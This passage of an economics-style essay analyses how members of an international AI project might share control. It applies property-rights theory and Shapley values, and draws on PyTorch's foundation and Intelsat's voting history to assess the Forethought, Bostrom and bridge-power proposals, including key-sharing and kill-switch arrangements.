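Under threshold control, any group of a fixed size can use the asset. If any two of L, P and Q can run the AI, L and P could earn 90 without Q, and P and Q could earn 60 without L. L alone would still get 20 from its own resources.

P adds nothing if it joins first, 70 if it joins just after L, 60 if it joins just after Q, and 30 if it joins last. P's share is the average over the six possible orders, which is 31.7. Q also gets 31.7, and L gets 56.7. P and Q each get 1.7 less than they would under unanimity, but in return no single member can stop the project.

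Threshold control also encourages more investment. P collects the return on a personal contribution whenever at least one other member has arrived before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders, so P keeps 8 of the 12 that its research team adds, just enough to pay for the team. In the investment example, the surplus is 1.33 out of a possible 1.5, compared with 1.25 when L owns everything. But embodied contributions benefit any pair, and all members matter equally to a pair, so each keeps only a third of what it adds. The surplus is then 0.83, the same as under unanimity.

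Ownership by L does better than the threshold only if L's contributions are much more productive than the others'. When contributions are personal, L keeps two thirds of the return on its own contributions under the threshold instead of all of it, while P and Q each keep two thirds of theirs instead of half. When contributions are embodied, L keeps a third instead of all, and P and Q each keep a third instead of nothing. With the costs in the investment example, L's investment would have to be more than about 1.6 times as productive as P's or Q's in both cases for ownership by L to produce the larger surplus.

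Hart and Moore explain the advantage over unanimity in their Proposition 3. However the members split into two groups, one group should be able to use each asset. Under unanimity, if L and P are on one side and Q is on the other, neither side can use the AI, so everyone's skills are worth less in bargaining than they could be. Any rule that always lets one side use each asset gives the members the same total incentive to make personal contributions, as long as each member's skills stay useful when any one partner leaves. With n members, the fractions of the return that they keep add up to (n + 1)/2, which is 2 for three members. If L owns the AI, L keeps 1 and P and Q keep ½ each. Under the two-of-three rule, each member keeps ⅔. Under unanimity, the fractions add up to only 1.

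A supermajority rule can also leave no group in control. If five members need four votes to use the AI, neither side of a three-two split can use it. Under this rule, each member keeps two fifths of the return on its personal contributions, compared with three fifths under a simple majority. With four members, requiring three votes causes deadlock whenever they split evenly. Requiring only two would let both pairs claim the same chips, so one member would need a casting vote.

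The benefit of majority rule shrinks as a project grows. With eleven equal members, each keeps about 55 percent of its return under majority rule, while under a single owner the other ten each keep 50 percent. The surplus is 4.36 under majority rule and 4.25 under a single owner, out of a possible 5.5. Hart and Moore conclude that when one member's investment matters far more than any other's, that member should be the owner, because no voting rule can raise the incentives of many small members much above half.

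Their strongest case for majority voting is one where the asset is useless unless more than half the members of what they call a key group take part. If the engineers of any two members could run the AI together, but no member's engineers could run it alone, the two-of-three rule would give control to exactly the groups that could use it.

### Two members against the third

The Shapley value assumes that all three members work together, so it doesn't show when two of them could do better by excluding the third. Under the two-of-three rule, L and P get 88.3 between them, but they could earn 90 without Q.

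P and L would do better still by agreeing in advance to negotiate as one. Together they can earn 90 without Q, and Q adds 30, so an even split of the gain leaves Q with 15 and gives them 105. Q would get no more than if L owned everything. P and Q could do the same to L, which would get 40 while they shared 80. Either pact earns its members 16.7 more together than they would get without one. P therefore has no reason to prefer one ally over the other based on payoffs alone, and old friendships or military alliances might decide who is left out.

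Embodied contributions make exclusion more tempting. Suppose Q supplies data that makes the AI worth 12 more to any pair that controls it, and Q can't take the data back. The whole project is now worth 132, but L and P could earn 102 without Q, L and Q could earn 102 without P, and P and Q could earn 72 without L. The three members' shares would have to total at least 138 to keep every pair from leaving, so however they divide the 132, some pair could earn more on its own.

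Unanimity prevents this, since no two members can run the AI without the third. To keep some of that protection, the treaty could let any two members decide most questions but require all three to agree before anyone cuts off a member or reduces its service. Q's hospitals would then keep running even if Q lost votes on new customers or the size of the next training run. Q would also need a say over successor models.

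A project with only two members would need a third voter, and Hart and Moore consider giving an outsider that vote. Each partner then keeps two thirds of the return on its personal contributions, but the outsider can charge for its support. If L and P built the AI alone and gave a neutral body the deciding vote, that body would receive 11.7 out of 90 under the Shapley value, although it had contributed nothing. Hart and Moore prefer choosing the owner by lottery, because each partner would then keep three quarters of the return. The members could forbid the neutral body to accept payment, but it would still decide the vote according to its own opinions.

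### Different assets for different members

Suppose instead that L holds the weights, P holds the compute and Q makes the deployment decisions. If the AI is useless without all three, each member can stop the others, so a treaty that divides control this way gives everyone a veto even without a veto clause. L gets 53.3 and P and Q get 33.3 each, as under unanimity, and the surplus in the investment example falls to 0.83 for either kind of contribution.

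A member that receives no asset does worse under divided control than under a sole owner. If L holds the weights, P holds the only data centre that can run them and Q holds nothing, Q needs permission from both. Q then gets 10, compared with 15 if L were the sole owner, while P gets 45 and L gets 65.

Under Hart and Moore's Proposition 8, assets that are useless without each other, like the yacht's galley and hull, should be under common control. Common control does not require a single owner, so a treaty that let any two members use both the weights and the compute would satisfy the rule. Giving the weights to L and the data centre to P would break it. Hart and Moore recommend separate control for unrelated assets, so Q could own its hospital software outright if nobody else's work depended on it.

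The International Space Station divides control by contribution. Under the agreement that fifteen governments signed in 1998, each partner keeps control over the modules it supplies, so the Columbus laboratory remains under European control. Partners also trade the use of their modules. Europe keeps 51 percent of the research space in Columbus, and most of the rest goes to the United States in return for electricity and other services. The partners try to decide shared matters by consensus, but NASA generally decides if they can't agree in time.

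Neither Russia nor the United States could easily run the International Space Station alone. Russian thrusters have mostly kept it in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the electricity that the Russian section uses. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the two countries kept operating the station together even as much of the other space cooperation between Russia and the West ended. It probably helped that each side could disable the other's half.

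The agreement doesn't give every partner that power. It treats Canada's robotic equipment as essential, so if Canada withdraws, it must hand over the drawings, software and spare parts that the United States needs to keep using the equipment. L might demand a similar clause for any data centre that P supplied.

Control over modules also did not keep one partner from depending on another for transport. After NASA retired its space shuttles in 2011, its astronauts could reach the station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, until an American company began flying them in 2020. The price of a Soyuz seat rose from a little over $20 million in 2008 to more than $80 million a decade later. Higher costs may explain part of the increase, but NASA had no other supplier. Members of an AI project might likewise divide control of the current model carefully and still depend on someone else for the chips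 needed for the next one.

The space station's method suits the physical parts of an AI project. P can keep control of a data centre on its own territory and let the others use some of its computing time. The weights can't be divided this way, because nobody can identify the part that came from P's data.

### Partners who hold back what they know

Splitting control can have a benefit that Hart and Moore's model leaves out. *A Theory of Firm Boundaries and Knowledge Sharing* (Fadeev and Powell, 2026) studies partners who must share secrets to make a project work but can't stop one another from misusing them. For example, two carmakers might need to combine their techniques in one car, and each could then use the other's technique in its own cars.

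In their model, each partner knows one fact, such as which of two equally likely designs works. A partner that tries to exploit someone else's fact gains b if it has the fact right and loses c if it has it wrong. It will therefore try only if the chance that it is right exceeds

c / (b + c)

Suppose L owns the AI and could gain 2 by using P's secret for itself, but would lose 3 by acting on a wrong guess. L would be tempted once it was more than 60 percent sure what the secret was. P can safely tell L only enough to make it 60 percent sure, so a project that depends on the secret succeeds 60 percent of the time. If P would gain 1 from misusing L's secret and lose 9 from a wrong guess, L could safely make P 90 percent sure. P should then own the AI, because L can reveal more to P than P can reveal to L, and P as owner can use its own secret without telling anyone.

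When a project depends on several secrets, the one its holder can least safely reveal limits the rest. Fadeev and Powell call it the bottleneck, and they find that the best owner is the one who raises these limits most, with each project weighted by its value. They assume that misuse destroys more value than all the projects create. If it did less damage, the partners might do better sharing everything and tolerating some misuse.

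In this model, unlike in Hart and Moore's, an outsider can be the best owner. If L and P don't trust each other, they could each tell more to a neutral operator that had little use for their secrets. Suppose each could safely reveal enough to make the operator 95 percent sure. If a mediator coordinated what they revealed, the project would succeed 95 percent of the time. If they spoke to the operator separately, both messages would have to be right, and the success rate would fall to about 90 percent, no better than with P as the owner.

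General Motors faced a version of this problem with Delphi, its parts subsidiary. Rival carmakers avoided Delphi because they feared it would pass their designs to General Motors, which spun it off in 1999. Fadeev and Powell work out when such a spin-off is worthwhile. Suppose two carmakers need the same supplier, and there is a 60 percent chance that each carmaker can be trusted with the other's secret and a 90 percent chance that an independent supplier can be trusted with either's. The supplier should be independent unless one carmaker's project is worth more than three times the other's. L could respond to the same worry by moving its data centres into a separate company that served all three members. An internal barrier between L and its own subsidiary could also work if the other members' projects didn't need L to make any decisions, though the model doesn't cover how to make such a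 barrier credible.

Fadeev and Powell identify two ways that separating control rights can eliminate the problem. If every productive step requires an asset, each partner can control the asset that uses its own secret, so nobody has to reveal anything. If misuse always requires an asset, each partner can control the asset that others would need to misuse its secret, which makes full disclosure safe.

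For an AI project, P might run any work that uses its raw data in its own data centre, or hold a right to refuse new training on that data anywhere. Either arrangement would cover specific data or machines, but not know-how that P's researchers had taught L's engineers, who could use it without any asset that P controls. If the members could enforce a ban on misuse, they wouldn't need ownership to protect their knowledge. A contract that only divided the project's profits would still let L gain privately from P's secrets.

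### A copy for each member

Because weights can be copied, each member could take a copy. If each has enough compute to run it, L can earn 60 alone, and P and Q can earn 30 each. Each keeps what it earns, since nobody needs anyone's permission. P gets 3.3 less than under unanimity because it can no longer threaten to stop L, but it gets its 30 without negotiating.

Each member also keeps the full return on its personal contributions, so the surplus reaches the ideal 1.5. An embodied contribution, such as better data, improves every copy. If the improvement is worth the same to each member, P gets only a third of the total benefit, through its own copy, so the surplus is again 0.83.

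If only L has the compute, a copy gives P no bargaining power, because P still needs L to run it. The members then get the same shares as if L owned everything. But if P and Q could each earn 20 on rented chips, they would get 25 each and L would get 70.

| Who controls the AI | L's share | P's and Q's shares | Surplus, personal contributions | Surplus, embodied contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
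| L alone | 90 | 15 each | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| All three by veto, or one essential asset each | 53.3 | 33.3 each | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Any two of three | 56.7 | 31.7 each | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| A copy and enough compute for each | 60 | 30 each | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| A copy for each, but only L has compute | 90 | 15 each | 1.25 | 0.5 |

On these numbers, copies look like the best arrangement, but the numbers leave out what the members can do to one another with their copies. Suppose a fourth state offers Q 15 for the weights, and the sale would cost L and P 20 each. Under the two-of-three rule, L and P can refuse. If Q has its own copy, it can hold up its partners, who have to pay it not to sell. Q would want at least 15, and L and P would pay up to 40 between them, so an even split of the gain gives Q 27.5. L and P might have to pay again when the next buyer appeared, and they couldn't be sure that Q hadn't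 already sold.

Each extra copy also adds a place where thieves can steal the weights. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of a theft each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft would be 14 percent with three sites and 40 percent with ten. A theft from Q's site would harm L just as much as a theft from its own.

The loss of joint restraint seems to me the most serious objection to separate copies. If three members share one model that takes two of them to run, any two can keep it switched off after a bad safety test. If each has its own copy, all three must agree to stop, so the least cautious member can continue whatever the others decide. Philosophers call a wider version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act, even if all of them mean well. A member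 that removed the model's safeguards or published the weights would be deciding for everyone, and nobody could reverse it.

The members could limit these risks by giving P and Q copies of an older model. If the old model is worth 10 to each of them, P and Q get 20 each, the same as if they had kept their own programmes running, and L gets 80. A leak would also do less damage, though the damage might still be great if the older model could find flaws in power grids. The fallback would lose value unless the treaty entitled P and Q to a newer model from time to time.

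### Access without a veto

P might not need its own copy if it had a right to use the joint one and nobody could block that use. Hart and Moore treat ownership as a bundle of two rights, to use an asset and to keep others from using it. In papers from 2006 and 2011, the economist Bel separated the first right, access, from the second, veto. In a lease, for example, the tenant has access and the landlord has the veto.

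*Ownership, access and sequential investment* (Mai, Smirnov and Wait, 2011) defines a group as controlling an asset if it has access and nobody outside the group holds a veto. Under this definition, if L, P and Q all have access to the AI but only L can veto its use, P and Q cannot control it without L, and L has the same power as a sole owner.

Bel found that when members and assets all make one another more productive, everyone should have access to everything and nobody should have a veto. Nobody can then threaten to withhold an asset. For the weights, this would give members the same shares as if each had a copy, but there would be only one set of weights to guard. It is harder to arrange for compute, because members would have to agree in advance how to divide the chips, and the treaty would have to cover what happens when demand grows.

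Giving every member access also means that no member can veto a dangerous use. The members could restore some restraint by giving a safety body a veto but no access, so that it couldn't gain from using the AI itself. That body could hold up all three members, so its veto would need to cover only a short list of cases.

Mai and colleagues show that vetoes can also be worthwhile when some members invest before others. In their example, scientists first develop a graphics processor and a manufacturer then sets up production. The parties cannot describe the research in a contract beforehand, but once it is done, they can sign one that shares the manufacturer's costs. This encourages the manufacturer to invest but reduces the scientists' reward for doing the research, because they pay part of those costs. Giving the scientists a veto can offset this by strengthening their incentive, even though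 it discourages the manufacturer.

Suppose P does the early research and data preparation for an AI project, and L later supplies most of the chips. P needs a veto more than L does, because L can protect itself by contract. L would need one more than P if L had developed the methods before P and Q joined, and they mainly paid for compute.

### PyTorch before and after Meta gave up control

Control of a project can move without changing who has access to it, as happened with PyTorch, the free software that researchers and companies use to build and train most of today's neural networks. Meta created PyTorch and ran it until September 2022, when it handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. A board that included Meta, Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google and Microsoft took over the strategic decisions. The licence still let anyone use, change and redistribute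 the code, as it always had.

Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, followed 4,138 contributors to PyTorch month by month from April 2020 to September 2023. They compared changes in how often employees of outside companies contributed code with changes among contributors with no known company affiliation. They treated April to September 2022 separately because the Linux Foundation had told a few companies about the plan before the announcement.

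Outside companies became more active. Their average contributor added code in about 11 percent of months before the change and about 15 percent afterwards. Yue and Nagle call this a 25.7 percent increase, although it is closer to 35 percent when measured from the starting level. The increase relative to unaffiliated contributors was statistically significant during the transition but not after the announcement, when the estimate was about the same size but less precise.

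Almost all of the increase came from companies that make chips. The share of months in which their contributors added code rose from about 10 percent to about 20 percent. The paper reports a rise of 47.1 percent, but its estimates imply the rate doubled. Among other companies, mainly cloud providers and application developers, the rate fell from about 12 to 11 percent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

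Yue and Nagle attribute the difference to hold-up. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its own chips, and that work loses its value if whoever controls PyTorch stops supporting those chips. An application developer mostly needs the software to keep working as it did, which the open licence already protected. The chip makers therefore depended more on Meta's decisions, and they invested more once Meta could no longer decide alone.

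ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could have had the same effect by increasing demand for AI chips. To check, Yue and Nagle compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a similar project that Google controls. Chip makers' activity relative to other companies rose 9.8 percentage points more on PyTorch than on TensorFlow, where it barely changed. This makes the demand explanation less likely, but competition between the two projects could still explain the difference, and the study covers only one change of control.

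The gain for PyTorch as a whole was small because Meta had always done most of the work, and its employees account for over 70 percent of recorded code changes. Meta promised in *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) to keep investing in the project. Its employees' activity rose during the transition and then dropped sharply, ending near or slightly below its earlier level. Yue and Nagle don't treat the drop as an effect of the new governance, because Meta chose the timing and may have had other reasons to do less. But the pattern is what the theory predicts when a dominant investor gives up sole control. Under the two-of-three rule, L invests less than it would as owner, and the project gains only if the others make up the difference.

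The transfer of control was also incomplete. The board decided business strategy, while the engineers who had run the project continued to make the technical decisions. Until at least July 2024, only Meta employees could give final approval to a change in the main code. Chip makers invested more anyway, which suggests that a vote on strategy can reassure a partner even while another member runs the system day to day. However, the chip makers had more to fall back on than P would, because they could have copied all of PyTorch and continued without the foundation if it had failed them.

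## How would published plans for an international AI project allocate control?

Only a few published plans for an international AI project are detailed enough to show who could make decisions and who could block them. The most detailed is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, which proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" owned mainly by governments. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

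Nine governments would found the project. Five of them already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build the AI, but would own the models itself. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

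Forethought wants a project with enough of a lead to slow down when a new system looks dangerous, but it doesn't want any single country to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Because the United States could probably build superintelligence without other countries, Forethought offers it a majority but tries to limit what that majority can do.

### Who could act and who could block

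Only countries could vote, and their votes would be proportional to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that stop training frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights.

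| What is at stake | Rule | Who can act | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | More than half the votes | The US alone | Only the US |
| Major decisions, such as deployment or releasing the weights | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | The US with five other founders and enough votes | The US, or any four founders |
| Decrypting the weights | Six of nine founders | Any six founders, with or without the US | Any four founders |
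| Running the data centres | Half of the compute in the US and half in other founding countries, with kill switches open to every founder | The countries that host them | Any founder, if each switch works alone |

Blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes. The eight smaller founders hold 15 percent, so they could not block one by votes alone. The non-founders' 33 percent also falls just short, so the nine founders, with 67 percent, could pass a major decision without them if all nine agreed.

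The smaller founders' influence over major decisions therefore comes from the rule that six founders must agree. Suppose a decision is worth 90 to the founders and enough non-founders support it. It needs the US and any five of the other founders, so the Shapley value gives the US 40 and each of the other founders 6.25. Without the founder rule, the US could pass the decision with the non-founders' votes and would get all 90.

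The keys to the weights are more evenly divided. The US would hold one of nine, the same as New Zealand. If the encryption works, four small founders could stop the US from decrypting the model. Six could decrypt it against US wishes and would have data centres outside the US to run it on, although the voting rules would forbid them to deploy it. New Zealand might have a key but no seat on the board, because seats are limited to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. If the eight founders divided their 15 percent of the investment according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent.

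Forethought includes the keys and kill switches in case the US seizes the data centres after building AGI. It concedes that the US might reject the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A small founder could make a breakdown of the project more damaging but couldn't stop the American half from running.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal lists the major decisions, which include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on how the AI should behave, deploying a model and amending the treaty. The list leaves out whether to train a successor, how large to make it, what to charge for access and how to divide the chips among members. The US could make all of the omitted decisions by itself, within a safety policy that would need two thirds of the votes. It could probably also let an American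 company train a frontier model outside the project, since the draft requires the project's approval but doesn't count that approval as a major decision.

The AI's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, would leave gaps too. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* says the most obvious arrangement would give the project's governing board the final say wherever the constitution is unclear. Forethought's draft lists changing the limits on the constitution as a major decision, but it does not list interpreting an unclear passage, so the US majority might decide what the passage means.

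### Fifty-two votes out of seventy-seven

The draft treaty protects the smaller founders less than the proposal it is meant to implement. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the condition that six founders must agree, as well as the kill switches and the divided weights. Forethought may have omitted them to keep the draft short, but under this text the US could release the weights over the objections of all eight smaller founders if it found another 14.7 percent of the votes elsewhere.

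The US might not need those votes. Shares owned by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought the entire 23 percent on offer, only 77 percent of the equity would have voting rights. The US would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5 percent, which is just over the two thirds it would need to amend the treaty by itself. If countries bought more than one point of the 23, the US would fall below two thirds. It would also have 67.5 percent of the votes on the project's first day, before any of these shares were sold, unless somebody could vote on behalf of the unsold ones.

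The 10 percent of equity reserved for countries in good standing raises a similar problem. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so a country that stays outside the project may get income from its equity but no votes. If none of the 10 percent carried votes, the US would keep two thirds of the votes until other countries had bought more than 11 percentage points of the equity on sale.

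If a major decision instead needed two thirds of all equity, including shares that can't vote, the US and the countries in good standing could gather only 62 percent after the same sale to companies. The eight smaller founders could then block the decision by acting together. Forethought doesn't specify which method of counting it intends, either in the proposal or in its footnotes. In a footnote, it accepts that the 52 percent share underrepresents most of humanity, but defends it on the assumption that the US would not agree to less.

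### Which founders would be dependent?

All eight smaller founders would be dependent parties, although most of them have little AI development of their own to shut down. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and that of the other six G7 members at about 79,000 combined. Under Forethought's draft, members could train a model with more than 10^27 calculations only with the project's approval and with checks that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. For Britain or Canada, this would mainly mean giving up the chance to build a frontier model with other countries.

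The US would accept the same ban, but it would be in a much better position than Britain or Canada if the project collapsed, because its companies would probably have done most of the development and half the project's chips would be on its territory. Its fallback position might also improve during the project.

The chip-making countries would have more protection. Forethought lists refusing to supply chipmaking machines among the threats that could persuade the US to join. A Dutch supplier could make the same threat later, as long as the US still needed new machines. But Forethought also expects the US to ask for guaranteed chip supplies as part of the deal, and its earlier report on Intelsat noted that American dependence on allies could end once the US owned enough chips to develop AGI. Suppliers can't withdraw chips they have already delivered, so those chips are like an embodied contribution.

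Non-founder countries in good standing would give up frontier training in return for cheap but restricted access to the models, a small share of equity and promises about their sovereignty. They could lose that standing through a major decision, and they would hold no keys. In a post advocating a treaty among middle powers to prevent superintelligence, eva b describes a strategy called "Vassal's Wager", in which a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning the race. Forethought's smaller founders would make a safer version of this bet if the keys and the founder rule survived, but if both were lost, they would be relying on American goodwill.

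Forethought replies that countries other than the US may have no better choice. If the alternative is an AI built by the US alone, they would have even less control over it. Forethought recommends that they form a coalition before negotiations begin so they can ask for more. It has also become less confident that any international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to get companies to make AI systems behave as intended.

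### What happened to America's votes in Intelsat

Forethought modelled its plan's voting rules on Intelsat's. Intelsat's 1964 founding agreement, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a share of the satellites and of the votes in proportion to what it paid. COMSAT, a private American company, held the US share and managed the system.

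The US began with a share of just over 60 percent. According to Forethought, the negotiators based the shares on expected telephone traffic and counted domestic calls of more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. Members of an AI project could similarly argue over whether to measure contributions in money, chips or data.

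The US could win an ordinary vote alone, but it couldn't hold a meeting without other members, because a quorum required at least 8.5 percentage points of the vote beyond the largest member's share. Proposals on fourteen important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 points beyond that share. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the US needed support from Europe. For some of these matters, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the members had not agreed after sixty days. The US could then go ahead with only Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could delay those decisions but not stop them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

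Intelsat's small members could combine their shares to reach the 1.5 percent needed for a seat on its governing committee. New Zealand might want the same option in Forethought's project. A member's earth station needed the committee's approval to use the satellites. A member could leave on three months' notice, but it had to pay what it already owed and part of the future cost of contracts signed before it gave notice. If the two sides couldn't agree on the amount, the committee decided it. If an AI project had similar terms, P could end up owing money and having no programme after it withdrew.

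The founding agreement let the US share fall as new countries joined, but capped the new members' combined share at 17 percent. According to Forethought, this guaranteed the US at least 50.5 percent. The agreement was also temporary. The US had promised its partners a later renegotiation in exchange for a quick deal on favorable terms. Everyone expected the US technological lead to shrink, and the US cared most about the early decisions.

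The members aimed to have permanent arrangements in force by January 1970, but the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* records that these took effect only in February 1973. The old rules applied until then, so the US kept its majority for three more years. The new agreement needed approval from two thirds of the member states, holding two thirds of the shares between them, so the US could veto it.

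Intelsat's permanent agreement capped the US vote at 40 percent, and COMSAT stopped managing the organization after a transition that lasted until 1979. By the mid-1990s COMSAT's investment share had fallen to 19 percent, which was still the largest of any member according to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Intelsat became a private company in 2001 (GAO, *Tax Policy*, 2004). Competition from fibre-optic cables and regional satellites had weakened it, and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the US government's interest in using it to gain influence.

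Intelsat's smaller members gained influence partly because the US expected its lead to shrink. Smaller members of an AI project can't count on the same outcome, because a lead in AI might grow if the best systems speed up the development of their successors. Forethought's draft would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the eight smaller founders might have spent years without frontier programmes of their own.

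### Shares in a company instead of seats in a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to one or more companies and encourage people, funds and governments around the world to buy shares in them. In his main example, a single American company called AGI Corp leads while friendly governments hold back its competitors. He is neutral between this and a version with several companies, which is closer to what exists now.

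Bostrom would allow several classes of share that earn the same profit but carry different numbers of votes. In his illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. If class C made up one share in a thousand and the rest were class A, class C holders would receive 0.1 percent of the profits and cast just over half the votes. Bostrom suggests reserving some class C shares for founders and limiting the rest to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. He wants both profits and votes to be widely spread.

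Even the company's majority shareholders would not have complete control, because the company would be subject to the law of its host country. The US government could block a product, vet staff or stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards. Bostrom proposes that the government promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company could also keep some data centres and weights abroad, so that the government could not take everything by seizing its American assets.

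Bostrom also proposes a technical safeguard in which each of a group of countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signal to the company's American data centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. He suggests that two thirds of the countries together should be able to stop them. Forethought's rule gives a cautious minority more power, because four of its nine founders could keep the weights locked, whereas under Bostrom's proposal it would take six of nine countries to turn the system off.

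Bostrom chose companies because governments and courts already know how to protect property, while a treaty organisation would be slower to set up and might need enormous public funding. He also thinks that if influential people in many countries own shares, they will have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. He compares inequality of ownership under this plan and under a project owned by the US alone, using the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates that shareholding worldwide scores around 0.9, and that a US project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

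In the version with several companies, a state that bought shares could keep its own programme as an alternative to the joint project. In the version with a single company, the state could lose that alternative, because cooperating governments might restrict competitors' access to chips.

Shares would not guarantee access either. Bostrom accepts that the US might restrict sales of the most capable AI abroad, and even to its own citizens, for national security reasons. P could then collect dividends but receive none of the product, as Iran did with Eurodif. When the US reviews foreign investments in sensitive companies, it can also limit the investors' voting rights.

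Critics doubt that a government would keep its promise to respect private ownership once a company became vital to national security. Bostrom answers that strong demand for American financial assets suggests investors still trust the US to keep its commitments. The computer scientist Wei Dai objects that the proposal would reward AI companies' leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replies that people don't currently pay extra tax for increasing such risks, and that it might be unfair to penalize them financially afterwards for following the incentives they faced.

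Bostrom also sees two advantages for foreign governments in Forethought's model. An official collaboration between states may seem more legitimate than an American company. It may also cost them less, because under Bostrom's own plan most of the tax on the company's profits would go to the country where it is based.

### A project without a superpower

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", their term for countries that have substantial AI talent and resources but can't sustain a frontier programme alone. They argue that a country risks being cut off or facing unfavorable terms if it buys American or Chinese AI, and will fall behind if it refuses to. They think the bridge powers could come close to the frontier by working together.

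The plan has no voting rule. It calls for governments to oversee the project while appointed managers run it, because long searches for consensus have slowed other international projects. The founding members would also have to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for all members, publish them openly or combine these methods. These options would leave dependent members in very different positions. In the example with L, P and Q, P got twice as much when it had a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it as when it relied on access that L could cut off.

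A few central sites would do much of the computing, so their host countries could gain influence even without extra votes. Abecassis and colleagues cite the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, with 24,000 specialised chips, a planned machine in France, and five larger European sites due to have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. They also suggest ways for national computing centres to train a model together while each keeps control of its own data and machines. They expect members' differing interests to make it hard for the project to withhold its technology from everyone else.

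The plan could make members dependent on the project even though it doesn't ban national programmes. Abecassis and colleagues hope that members' AI companies will use the shared model to develop applications instead of duplicating the basic work. A company that did this for several years would probably lose the staff and experience needed to build a frontier model. The project itself would depend on imported chips, most of which American companies sell.

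Forethought lists the threat of an "Airbus for AGI", a joint effort by countries outside the US, among the ways to persuade the US to share control. Such a partnership might be most valuable to the smaller founders in Forethought's plan before they signed. If credible, it would give them a better alternative to joining, but the ban on frontier training would remove that alternative once they joined. They would therefore need to use the threat to secure lasting rights, such as the founder rule and the keys, while they could still carry it out.

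It isn't clear how credible the threat would be. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading computer cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, but warn that their estimates are uncertain. Bostrom's objections to an AI project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, also apply here. Staff from many countries would make secrets harder to protect, and the project might move more slowly than a company. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests a looser form of cooperation, in which governments make binding commitments to buy technology from one another's suppliers. This would avoid arguments over control, but the governments would not have a joint model.

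### A board for an American project

If the US decided to build AGI alone, its allies would not have the votes or keys that Forethought's plan would give them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project safer, without endorsing it. It proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, particularly training a new model or giving an existing one more freedom to act.

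This would cover the decision about successors that Forethought's draft leaves to a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require the project to show that a system was safe before moving to the next stage of development, and would let both technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. Work would stop by default until the board was satisfied. An international project could adopt the same rule and require six of its nine founders to approve each new training run. Four founders could then block a run they considered dangerous, or delay it until the US offered them better terms.

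## Should control change hands when agreed events occur?

The members could let L run the AI as sole owner, which is quick and keeps L's incentives strong, and agree in advance on events that would move control to someone else. Similarly, managers run a company while it pays its debts, and its creditors can take over when it stops paying. A board that must approve every training run, by contrast, has the same power throughout the project.

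### Control that depends on a bad year

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, study a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur who has a project but no money. The investor cares only about financial returns. The entrepreneur also gets private benefits from running the business, such as pride or reputation, which she can't transfer to the investor.

Suppose the project costs 60 and the investor receives all the money it makes. Good and bad years are equally likely, and someone must later decide whether to carry on or sell the business.

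| | Money if they carry on | Her private benefit if they carry on | Money if they sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Bad year | 10 | 40 | 60 |

Counting both kinds of benefit, they should carry on in a good year and sell in a bad one, for an average of 85. An investor with permanent control would sell in both, lowering the average to 70, because it ignores the private benefit and she has no money to pay it to carry on.

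If the entrepreneur had permanent control, she would carry on in a good year. In a bad year the investor would have to pay her to sell, and an even split of the gain would leave the investor with 15. The investor would then average 42.5, too little for it to fund the project. But if the entrepreneur controls the business in good years and the investor controls it in bad ones, the investor averages 65 and the parties make the best decision every time.

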